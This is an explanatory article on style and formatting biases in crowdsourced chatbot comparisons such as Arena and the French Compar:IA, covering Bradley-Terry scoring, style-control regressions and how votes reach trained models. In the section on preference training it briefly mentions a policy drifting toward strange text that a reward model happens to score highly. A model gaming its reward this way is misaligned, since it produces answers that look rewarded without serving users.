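# Formatting and Style Preferences in Crowdsourced Chatbot Comparisons and Their Effect on Trained Models

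## How blind chatbot comparisons work and how votes reach a trained model

Crowdsourced chatbot comparisons rank AI assistants by public vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed language models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model then turns the votes into a ranking. The best-known site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. It grew out of LMSYS, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes as a collaboration between several universities, including Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and by February 2026 Arena put the total above five million.

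Votes on blind comparison sites go more often to answers that are longer and have more bold text, headers and lists. Researchers disagree about how much of this pattern is a bias and how much reflects better answers. The disagreement matters beyond the sites' rankings because developers can also use people's votes to train models and to choose which version to release. Evidence that voters reward style does not by itself establish that scoring models trained on their votes learn the same preference, or that the assistants people use every day show it.

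### One battle

The site calls a single comparison a battle. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how battles worked in 2023 and 2024. The visitor writes a prompt on any subject, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation before voting for one of the two models, declaring a tie, or choosing "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, because a voter who knew that one answer came from a famous company could vote on reputation. The site still hides the names until then, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not affect the ranking.

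Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over grading because they saw no way to make a large crowd of strangers grade by the same standard. Later evidence supports them. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Voters' standards changed, but they still ranked the answers the same way. A stable ranking can still rest on a poor reason, since a constant preference for bold text would produce the same result.

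To test how carefully people vote, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, re-judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with an individual expert in 73% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pairing and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to crowd voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The crowd's agreement with experts is respectable for anonymous volunteers, but it leaves room for style to matter, because voters who do not check the facts have to decide on something else.

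### From votes to a score

Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor one number for its strength. Write β_A for the strength of model A and β_B for that of model B. The model then assumes that

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the strengths are equal, the difference β_A − β_B is zero and the probability that A wins is one half. This difference is the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences. A computer estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression, with each battle as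 one observation.

LMSYS did not start out this way. It first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after each game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post of that December, explains the switch to Bradley-Terry: a chess player improves or declines, but a fixed version of a language model stays as it is, so the order of the battles should not matter. The Elo scale survived the change. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that borrows the same scale, writes out the conversion from a strength β to a rating R:

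R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

The factor 400 / ln 10 is about 173.7, so one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Arena calls this kind of rescaling "purely cosmetic". *GenAI Arena* (2024) describes an evaluation platform for generative models that follows Chatbot Arena in using Bradley-Terry. Its example has one model rated 1200 and another rated 1100. The 100-point gap is 100 / 173.7 = 0.576 in log-odds, which gives odds of e^0.576 = 1.78 to 1. The higher-rated model should therefore win about 1.78 / 2.78 = 64% of the time.

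Gaps at the top of the table are smaller than that. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's released ranking code, includes a sample table of ten leading models from 2025. The first model scored 1124 and the tenth 1061, so the leader would beat the tenth in about 59% of battles. The third through eighth models were within 22 points of one another. If a model's style raised its win rate from 50% to 53% against an equal opponent, it would gain 20 points, enough to move the eighth model in that table to fourth.

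The Bradley-Terry formula covers only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. The ranking code reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) counts both "tie" and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side. Two excellent answers therefore affect the scores in the same way as two useless ones. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that a more detailed treatment of ties fits the votes much better.

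β matters to the dispute over style because it is a single number that combines correctness, clarity, length, layout and charm in whatever proportion they sway voters. The regression can include further terms, and Arena's style control adds some to estimate the effect of presentation separately.

### Formatting in one example

"Formatting" here means the visible markup of an answer. Suppose that somebody asks why a loaf of bread did not rise. A model might reply in plain text:

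> Bread usually fails to rise because the yeast is dead, the water was too hot, or the dough needed more time. You can check the yeast by stirring it into warm water with a pinch of sugar. It should foam within ten minutes.

The same answer in markdown, a system of plain-text marks that chat interfaces display as headers, bold words and lists, looks like this:

> #### Why bread fails to rise
>
> - **Yeast:** it is dead.
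> - **Water:** it was too hot.
> - **Time:** the dough needed more.
>
> **To check the yeast,** stir it into warm water with a pinch of sugar. It should foam within ten minutes.

Both versions give a baker the same facts. The second has one header, three list items and four stretches of bold text, and most studies measure formatting by having a program count such features. Length is harder to isolate. A third version with a paragraph on old flour would be longer but would also contain more advice, so people could vote for it for either reason.

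### How preference data trains a model

A pair of answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one, is a piece of preference data. A battle with a decisive vote yields exactly that. Developers who want to train on such data face an obvious shortage: a model in training writes huge numbers of new answers, and nobody has voted on them. A reward model fills the gap. It is usually a language model that its developers have altered to read a prompt and an answer and to output one number, the reward r. Training adjusts it until the preferred answers in the data tend to get the higher number, according to the rule

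P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(r(first) − r(second))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to individual answers instead of whole models. Arena scores each model as a whole, but a reward model scores the text of each answer, so any feature of the text that predicts the vote can raise the reward, whether or not it improves the answer.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a language model, called the policy, using the reward model's scores in place of the public's judgements. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because otherwise the policy can end up producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.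 Since the policy keeps producing new answers throughout training, a small error in the reward model can grow into a large effect on those answers. Experiments have tested this possibility by deliberately planting a preference for bold text.

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model. It takes the recorded pairs and trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For each answer, let d be the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. DPO then maximises the logarithm of

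sigmoid(λ × (d(preferred) − d(rejected)))

over all the pairs, where λ is a constant that controls how far the policy may move. The policy's own change in probability does the work of the reward. If the preferred answers contain more lists than the rejected ones, the procedure makes lists more probable, along with everything else that sets the preferred answers apart.

Best-of-n sampling needs no change to the policy. The policy writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, either to show to the user or to use as a training example. Suppose a policy formats half of its answers, and the reward model gives formatted answers a tiny bonus when the content is equally good. If n = 4 and all the answers are equally good in content, the winner will be unformatted only if all four answers are, which happens one time in sixteen. Selection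 therefore raises the share of formatted answers from 50% to about 94%. The size of the bonus makes no difference here, because the system keeps the answer with the highest score regardless of the margin.

An LLM judge is a language model that is given two answers and asked to choose the better one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, presents it as a scalable way to approximate preferences that would be very expensive to collect from people. Expert labels in the Berkeley test, for example, took three to five minutes each. In the same test, a GPT-4 judge agreed with individual experts in 76% to 81% of cases, about as often as the crowd did. These agreement rates don't show whether the judge recognises good answers or shares the crowd's bias toward tidy ones.

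### Three routes from the vote to the assistant

The most direct route is to train on the votes themselves. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers "to help them build better models". Under its April 2026 leaderboard policy, it also gives conversation data to companies whose unreleased models it tests, so that they can improve those models, and publishes a portion of its data for anyone to use. The policy doesn't specify how each company uses the data, which may go into training or may only help staff find weak spots.

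Developers can also train against a reward model or an LLM judge that imitates the voters. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEvals, which ranks models with reward models based on millions of real votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Arena built these reward models for evaluation, but such models can in principle also supply the score in PPO or best-of-n sampling.

The last route involves no training on votes. A company makes several variants of a model, enters them in Arena under code names, and releases the one that scores best. Arena's policy lets a provider test multiple variants before release and receive the results privately once each variant has enough votes, at least 1,000. If the variants differ in how much formatting they use and voters like formatting, the choice will tend to favour the more formatted variant, even though no one set out to produce it. LMArena tells its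 users that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released". This is the company's description of its own influence, and confirming it for particular models would take evidence about those models.

### Bias, quality or a mixture

If 60% of voters choose the bread answer with the list, one explanation is that they are biased toward answers that look thorough, even when they learn nothing more from them. Another is that the list is part of what makes the answer good, because a cook in the middle of baking can find the likely cause at a glance. Both may be true at once, in proportions that change with the question, since a list that suits a recipe would be out of place in a letter of condolence.

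The two answers in a real battle almost never have the same content. Stronger models may write better answers and also format more, in which case formatted answers would win often even if no voter cared about formatting. Model strength would then be a confounder, a factor linked to both the feature under study and the outcome. Researchers can deal with it by adjusting for it statistically or by showing people identical content with different formatting. Neither method can separate bias from usefulness. A preference that persists when the content is fixed shows that presentation affects votes, but calling it a bias requires a further standard, such as whether readers of the formatted answer understood more or would stand by their choice after checking the facts.

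## Chatbot Arena's style control

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's ranking did not match many users' opinions of the models. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI had released in July, shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's very large Llama 3.1 405B. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, ranked sixteenth. In the blog post *Does style matter?*, LMSYS, the team that ran the site, suspected that presentation explained much of the mismatch.

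LMSYS illustrated the suspicion with two hypothetical models. One writes good code and accurate answers but keeps them short. The other is less often correct but writes long, flowery, beautifully formatted replies. If voters split evenly between the two, the plain Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, and the leaderboard doesn't show that they earned it in different ways. LMSYS therefore introduced style control, which adds the style differences between the two answers to the regression to estimate each model's strength with measured style held constant.

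### Adding style to the regression

The plain regression has one column per model. For battle i, the row X_i has +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that row by the list of strengths β leaves β_left − β_right, which is the log-odds that the left-hand model wins. Style control gives each battle a second row, Z_i, with one column per style feature, and a second list of coefficients, γ:

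P(left wins) = sigmoid(X_i·β + Z_i·γ)

LMSYS estimates β and γ together from the recorded votes. Each entry of γ is a style coefficient, the estimated change in the log-odds of winning for one unit of difference in a style feature. LMSYS cited *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) as a recent use of the same standard technique. That paper estimates what the preference between two answers would be if they were the same length.

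LMSYS chose four features: the length of the answer in tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. A plain difference in length would have been a poor measure, because twenty extra tokens change a short answer a great deal and a long one hardly at all. LMSYS therefore divided the difference by the sum, (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the values for the two answers:

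- 520 tokens against 500: 20 / 1020 ≈ 0.020
- 40 tokens against 20: 20 / 60 ≈ 0.333
- 600 tokens against 300: 300 / 900 ≈ 0.333

The length feature depends only on r, the ratio of one answer's length to the other's, and equals (r − 1) / (r + 1). It is 0 when the answers are equally long, 0.333 when one is twice as long as the other (r = 2), and approaches 1 as r grows.

The formula gives odd results for headers, bold and lists because many answers have none. One header against none gives 1, the largest possible value, and so does ten against none, while ten against five gives only 0.333. As published, the formula therefore mostly reflects whether one answer uses a kind of formatting that the other lacks. When neither answer has any, the formula divides zero by zero, which is undefined, so the code must assign a value, presumably zero.

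Finally, LMSYS normalised each feature to make the coefficients comparable. The post does not define this step, but the usual procedure is to subtract the feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. If LMSYS did this, one unit of length is one standard deviation of the length feature across all battles. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.3, the 600-token answer would be 1.11 units ahead of the 300-token one, and the 520-token answer only 0.07 units ahead of the 500-token one.

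### The size of the coefficients

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with only the three formatting features, and with only length.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The sigmoid in the published formula uses natural logarithms, so 0.249 should mean that an answer one unit longer than its rival, from an equally strong model, has odds of e^0.249 = 1.28 to 1 and wins 56.2% of the time. This advantage equals 0.249 × 173.7, or about 43 Arena points. With the invented standard deviation of 0.3, the 600-token answer would beat the 300-token one in 56.9% of battles, and the 520-token answer would win 50.4%. The formatting coefficients are much smaller. One extra unit is worth about 5 points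 for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold, and an answer that leads by one unit on all three gains about 13 points.

The scale of the coefficients is somewhat uncertain. In a note on extending the Bradley-Terry model, Arena converts coefficients into scores by multiplying them by 400 and adding 1000, which gives the usual Arena points only if the coefficients are base-10 log-odds. On that scale, 0.249 would mean odds of 1.77 to 1, a win rate of 64% and about 100 points. But the formula in the August 2024 post supports the smaller figures, as does a rough check against later data, described below.

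The formatting coefficients shrink sharply once length enters the regression. Lists fall from 0.111 to 0.031, a drop of 72%, while bold falls by 66% and headers by 45%. The likely reason is that answers with many lists also tend to be long, and voters favoured long answers. If a regression has no term for length, the formatting terms pick up part of its effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. For ordinary linear regression it follows an exact rule, which holds approximately for logistic regression too:

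lists without length ≈ lists with length + d × length

Here d estimates how much longer an answer tends to be, in units of length, for each extra unit of lists when headers and bold stay the same. Substituting LMSYS's figures gives 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + d × 0.249, so d is about 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.15 for bold and 0.08 for headers.

Adding formatting variables barely changed the length coefficient, which went from 0.267 to 0.249. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that the formatting effects were "second order". This is a fair reading of the table, but the list coefficient of 0.031 estimates only the effect of a list on an answer of the same length. A habit of writing lists may also lead a model to include more items, in which case some of the extra length results from the formatting. The total effect of the habit could therefore be larger than 0.031, though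 probably smaller than 0.111, since some long answers with lists would have been long anyway.

### Five models in sixth place

Five models in LMSYS's main table tied for sixth place on raw votes. After style control, they ranked fourth, sixth, ninth, eleventh and eighteenth. The table below shows how these models and Claude 3 Opus ranked when LMSYS controlled for length alone, formatting alone, or both.

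| Model | Raw votes | Length | Formatting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August test version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell nine places when LMSYS controlled for either length or formatting alone, and twelve when it controlled for both. GPT-4o-mini dropped more with the formatting control than with the length control. Claude 3 Opus rose two places with the length control and eight with the formatting control.

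That last result is possible even though the coefficients make length much more important, because the regression changes a model's score by roughly the style coefficient times the model's average lead or deficit on that feature. A small coefficient can therefore greatly change the score of a model whose formatting is far from the average. Opus would rise if its answers were nearly as long as its rivals' but much plainer. The formatting coefficients are also larger in the formatting-only regression, because they absorb some of the effect of length. This may be why Opus rose to eighth there and only to tenth with both controls.

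LMSYS also applied style control to hard prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first, and Llama 3.1 405B from fourth to third. Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh whether LMSYS controlled for length, formatting or both. GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh with both controls, but only to seventh with either one alone. Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to twelfth with the length control, eighth with the formatting control and thirteenth with both, so length accounted for more of its rank on these prompts than formatting did. LMSYS wrote in its summary that Llama rose substantially, but in its tables Llama gained one place on hard prompts and rose overall only when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone.

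Rank is a coarse measure because models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank, and many models in the middle of the table have similar scores. A copy of the leaderboard on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, from about March 2025, lists raw and style-controlled ranks side by side. Models at rank 15 had raw scores as high as 1304, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at rank 28, had 1283. A correction of about 20 points could therefore move a model a dozen places.

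In the same copy, style control raised all six Claude models in the top 62 by 9 to 22 places each. Claude 3 Opus went from 54th to 37th, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 34th to 39th and Grok-2-mini from 38th to 51st. The pattern of August 2024 had lasted into the following year, with many new models on the board. Measured style explained only part of the original puzzle, since on LMSYS's figures GPT-4o-mini still tied with one older version of GPT-4 Turbo and ranked ahead of another after the correction.

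### The same votes with two explanations

A hypothetical example shows what style control is for and how it can go wrong. Suppose a verbose model V and a terse model T are equally good, and voters favor longer answers as strongly as LMSYS found. The two models meet in 2,000 battles. In 1,000 of them, V's answer is one unit longer, and V wins 562. In the other 1,000, the answers are equally long, and V wins 500.

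V has won 1,062 of 2,000 battles, or 53.1%. The plain Bradley-Terry model can only attribute this surplus to V's strength. The log-odds are ln(0.531 / 0.469) = 0.124, so V is rated about 22 points above a model that is equally good. Adding a length term to the regression correctly removes this lead, because the battles between equally long answers show that the two models are level, and the battles in which one answer is longer give a length coefficient of 0.249.

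The same votes could also arise if voters did not care about length at all. In the 1,000 battles where V wrote more, it might have added something useful, such as a warning about a side effect or a step that T had skipped, and voters might have chosen V a little more often because its answers were better. V would still win 562 of these battles and 500 of the other kind, so the regression would still give a length coefficient of 0.249 and no difference in strength. Style control would then have removed 22 points that reflected better answers. If half of the advantage came from padding and half from useful additions, V should keep about 11 points, but the votes would not reveal that either.

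Style control solves part of the confounding problem. Strong models may write longer answers, and a regression that ignored the models' identities would then mistake the effect of strength for an effect of length. LMSYS's regression gives each model its own β, which absorbs whatever is constant about the model, including its average length. The length coefficient comes from the remaining variation, such as battles in which V's answer was longer than T's by more than usual. If V's answers had been exactly one unit longer than T's in every battle, those battles could not have separated length from strength.

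Confounding remains at the level of the single answer, because when one model's answer is unusually long, it may also be unusually good. LMSYS acknowledged this and gave the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. This makes the answer longer and can also make it more accurate. Style control also assumes that a coefficient estimated from differences among a model's own answers applies to differences between models, but length may not mean the same thing in both cases.

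The same difficulty appears in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) from Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services. The report describes an arena inside the company's chat application and a regression of the same form that also includes the difference in loading time. Users favoured longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guessed that users subconsciously associate a wait with deeper thought, but acknowledged that unmeasured confounders might explain the result.

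When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from second place to seventh, and the ordinary version fell from second to fourth. In Scale AI's data, extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time can therefore also remove some of the benefit of extended thinking.

LMSYS called its analysis observational, meaning that it studied votes as they came in without intervening, and promised randomised trials on length and formatting. These trials would randomly choose which answers to lengthen or format more heavily, so that length and formatting would not depend on an answer's quality. Arena later republished the post as *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, crediting Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang. In that version the trials are still a plan, and Arena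 does not appear to have published one since.

### Later votes

The coefficients changed little in April 2025, when Chen, Chiang and colleagues refitted the regression with extra terms for emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The new coefficients were 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold. The length coefficient was about 4% lower than in August 2024, and the formatting coefficients were again small, though the one for headers was now larger than the one for lists. The researchers acknowledged that the refit has the same limitation as the original.

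At the end of July 2025, Arena released about 140,000 battles from the previous three months. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients had been "fairly stable" over time, but it shows them in a chart without figures, so it is hard to judge how much they moved. The site changed considerably during this period. A new interface in late May let people continue a conversation after voting, and the share of coding and difficult prompts had risen. The stable coefficients therefore suggest that the link between length and votes did not depend on one version of the site. They don't explain the link, because they would be stable whether voters consistently preferred length itself or better answers were consistently longer.

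The release included token and markdown counts for every answer, so outsiders could test the pattern themselves. Liu (2026) independently analyzed the roughly 98,000 battles he could use. He described each answer by eleven features, including word count, bold text, bullet points, paragraphs, sentence length and a flattery score. He then tried to predict the winner from the differences in these features, without using the models' names or any information about what the answers said.

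Liu measured success with the AUC, the probability that the regression ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. His regression scored 0.656, where chance is 0.5. McFadden's R², which measures how much the regression improves the fit over a model with no features, was 0.044. It does not measure explained variance, so it does not support Liu's conclusion that style leaves about 96% of the variance in preferences unexplained. An R² of 0.044 means that the regression typically gives the actual outcome a probability of roughly 51.5%, compared with 50% for the model with no features, so style is only a weak predictor of any single vote.

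In Liu's analysis, word count was by far the strongest predictor, as LMSYS had also found. Bullet points had a slightly negative coefficient, whereas LMSYS had found a small positive one for lists. These two results are hard to compare because Liu included paragraphs and numbered lists as separate features, and when features are correlated, the sign of a small coefficient can depend on which others the regression includes. Flattery had no detectable effect.

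Liu's regression did not control for model strength, so his overall result could reflect strong models writing more. To address this, he looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these matchups, model identity predicted the winner with an AUC of only 0.53, but style still reached 0.585. The coefficient on word count fell 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraphs and bullet points became more important. The drop in the word count coefficient would be expected if model strength explained much of the apparent effect of length.

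Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched is too strong. An AUC of 0.585 is only modestly better than chance. Even when two models are evenly matched, one can answer a given question better, and its answer may also be longer or tidier. Using close matchups rules out the models' overall strength as the whole explanation but, like style control, does not rule out the quality of individual answers as a confounder.

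The result helps clarify the scale of LMSYS's coefficient. If the length feature is normally distributed, a coefficient of 0.249 per standard deviation should give length alone an AUC of about 0.57 on the natural-logarithm reading and about 0.66 on the powers-of-ten reading. Liu's eleven features together reached only 0.585 among models of similar strength, which is much closer to the natural-logarithm reading of 43 points. The check is rough, because answers from similar models may differ less in length than answers from all models.

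### From an option to the default ranking

LMSYS introduced style control as an alternative view of the leaderboard, and the copy from about March 2025 still put the raw rank first and the controlled rank second. By late August that year the order had changed. On 26 August, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that the leaderboard for search-assisted answers would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" while it studied how style works in search. This exception makes sense only if other leaderboards already defaulted to style control. The changelog begins on 14 July and has no entry for the switch. Arena says in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) that it has logged all changes of method there since that month, so the switch most likely came in late spring or early summer 2025.

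The style-controlled ranking has remained part of the site. LMArena released Arena's ranking code as an open package, which includes the extension for extra features and an example notebook that reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard. In 2026, the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Arena's public leaderboard data was missing a model in the website's top ten, and a maintainer added the model by hand.

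The exception for search also shows a weakness of estimating one length coefficient over all prompts. The coefficient is an average, so it corrects too much where voters care little about length and too little where they care a lot. Arena judged the difference large enough on search answers to drop the correction there for now.

Since style control became the default, longer answers and extra lists help a model's rank less than they would on raw votes, although a model can still gain from any kind of style that the regression leaves out. The 140,000 released battles still record each voter's original choice, with token and markdown counts in separate columns. A developer who trains a reward model on those choices therefore trains it on any preference the voters had for length and formatting, unless the developer corrects for it.

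### Position, facts and behaviour in 2026

In May 2026 Arena applied the same technique to two biases unrelated to how an answer looks. Since March it had turned 10% of sessions in which people chatted with one model into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's changelog, voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression and began counting the votes. The position term can be a feature that equals 1 in every such battle. Because the regression estimates the left-hand model's chance of winning, the feature's coefficient is the left side's advantage in log-odds.

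Screen position is an easier case than length. If the site assigns sides at random, position is unrelated to answer quality, so Arena can remove its effect without losing anything of value. It is less clear whether Arena should remove the advantage a model gets when the preceding answer came from the same developer. LMArena's July 2025 analysis found that the win rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped much less in the second round of a conversation when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model. A model may continue a text better when a closely related model wrote it, and a person who always uses one developer's models would benefit from that.

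In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as human preference, and it offered a factuality adjustment for its text and search scores. Style control removes the effect of style, which voters perhaps should not reward, while the factuality adjustment adds a measure of accuracy, which voters often overlook, as the Berkeley students' fact-checking had suggested two years earlier.

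Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, moves further from head-to-head battles. It ranks models on longer tasks that involve tools, based on how users and models behave during the task. Its signals include whether the user marks the task as a success, whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages, whether the model acts on corrections, and errors in tool use. Arena's method, which it calls causal tracing, randomly chooses the model and other parts of the system and estimates how much each choice improves the results. This is a randomised trial of models and components, but it doesn't vary the style of an answer while keeping the rest the same.

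Style can still influence some of these signals, since a user may praise a well-presented report without checking it. It has less influence on others, such as command failures. Arena at first scored how quickly a model recovered after a command failed, which gave no credit to a model whose commands never failed. In October 2026 it replaced that measure with the number of failures per command, and a language model now judges which commands count as failures.

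## The French arena Compar:IA and other replications

Arena's style coefficients come from one site's votes, so they could reflect that site's visitors or the models it offers. Other arenas provide a check, and the most detailed check comes from Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's digital directorate.

Compar:IA opened in October 2024 to collect French prompts and preferences, because developers had little such public data outside English. Comparisons work as they do on Arena, and visitors need no account. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and that about 89% of its prompts were in French. Many people use it at school or university, and science and education together make up about 32% of the topics.

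The data are public, but the licence terms restrict the use of answers from proprietary models, and from some open ones, to analysis and evaluation. Some users train models on the rest. The Compar:IA team surveyed people who had requested access, and about a third of the 25 who replied named model training as a use.

### The votes and the answers behind them

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a preprint that appeared on 30 September, analyses 137,293 French votes with a clear winner from Compar:IA's July 2026 data. The study is independent of Arena but not of Compar:IA, which Zilinskas works on. The regressions cover the 116 models with at least 100 battles each.

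Visitors can keep chatting after they vote, and did so in 11.2% of battles. To avoid explaining votes with text that visitors had not yet seen, the researchers rebuilt both sides' answers as they stood at the moment of the vote. They also removed any hidden reasoning that the site had stored with the answers.

A program then counted the bold passages, headers, list items, emoji and code blocks in each answer. The researchers subtracted one answer's count from the other's, divided the difference by its standard deviation, and added the result to the Bradley-Terry regression, as in Arena's style control. They report the effects as changes in the odds of winning. For example, +19.0% for bold means that between two equally strong models, the one whose answer has one standard deviation more bold passages wins with odds of 1.19 to 1, or 54.3% of the time.

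| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates for headers and lists fall by about 60% when the other formatting features are added to the regression, because these features usually appear together. Bold is the strongest formatting feature in every column. Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether features interact, for instance whether bold has a larger effect in an answer that already has headers. None of the ten pairings was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

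The last column covers only the 127,092 battles with every measurement, and the researchers capped extreme differences in it. On these battles, the estimate for bold is +20.4% with formatting alone, so the change of sample does not explain the drop. Adding length and language reduces the estimate to +11.0%, or about 18 Arena points. The effect of lists can no longer be distinguished from zero.

Part of the raw pattern comes from differences between models. Without controlling for which model wrote each answer, the estimate for bold is +29.1% instead of +11.0%, and the estimate for vocabulary variety is +32.3% instead of +16.8%. The models people liked tended to use more bold and more varied vocabulary. Even the estimates that control for the model can still reflect the quality of individual answers, as Arena's can.

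### Vocabulary variety and length

The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words such as "the" recur. "The dog chased the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.80. "The dog chased the cat and the cat chased the bird" uses more vocabulary, but it has six different words out of eleven, a ratio of 0.55. When chatbot answers differ greatly in length, the plain ratio therefore largely measures how short they are.

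The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, avoids most of this problem. It is the average of the ratios for words 1 to 50, words 2 to 51, and so on to the end of the answer, so it measures short and long answers alike on stretches of 50 words. In the French data, MATTR has almost no relation to length, with a rank correlation of 0.05.

In the joint regression, the plain type-token ratio has a coefficient of −26.3%, while MATTR has one of +16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues attribute the negative coefficient to length and do not interpret it further, so it is not clear evidence that voters dislike varied vocabulary. Because the plain ratio falls as answers get longer, it can absorb part of the link between length and votes, so the +8.3% coefficient for length probably understates that link. Length had the largest coefficient when the researchers added it to formatting alone, but its coefficient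 shrank once they added the language measures.

The MATTR result held when the method changed. It was +12.7% with a different diversity measure, +11.7% without common French function words, and +13.3% without capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names. These checks make it unlikely that a quirk of the measure produced the result, but they do not show that voters enjoy rich prose, because answers with specific technical detail also use a wider range of words. Readability scores added little.

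Length also mattered more among short answers, and vocabulary variety more among long ones. For answers below the median length of 691 tokens, a one-unit lead in length raised the odds by 44.6%, and a one-unit lead in variety raised them by 4.5%. Among longer answers, the figures were 6.3% for length and 16.5% for variety. This pattern fits a preference for completeness better than a preference for length itself, although voters who judged thoroughness at a glance could also produce it.

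### One question or several

About 89% of the votes came after a single question. Bold text mattered much more in these votes than in those cast after two or more questions.

| Feature | One question | Two or more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

When two models are equal, the one with a one-unit lead in bold wins 56.5% of single-question battles and 51.8% of longer ones. After the researchers controlled for length and language, the effect of bold was still larger in single-question battles (+15.8%) than in longer ones (+3.1%). The effect of vocabulary variety was similar in both, at +16.2% and +13.7%.

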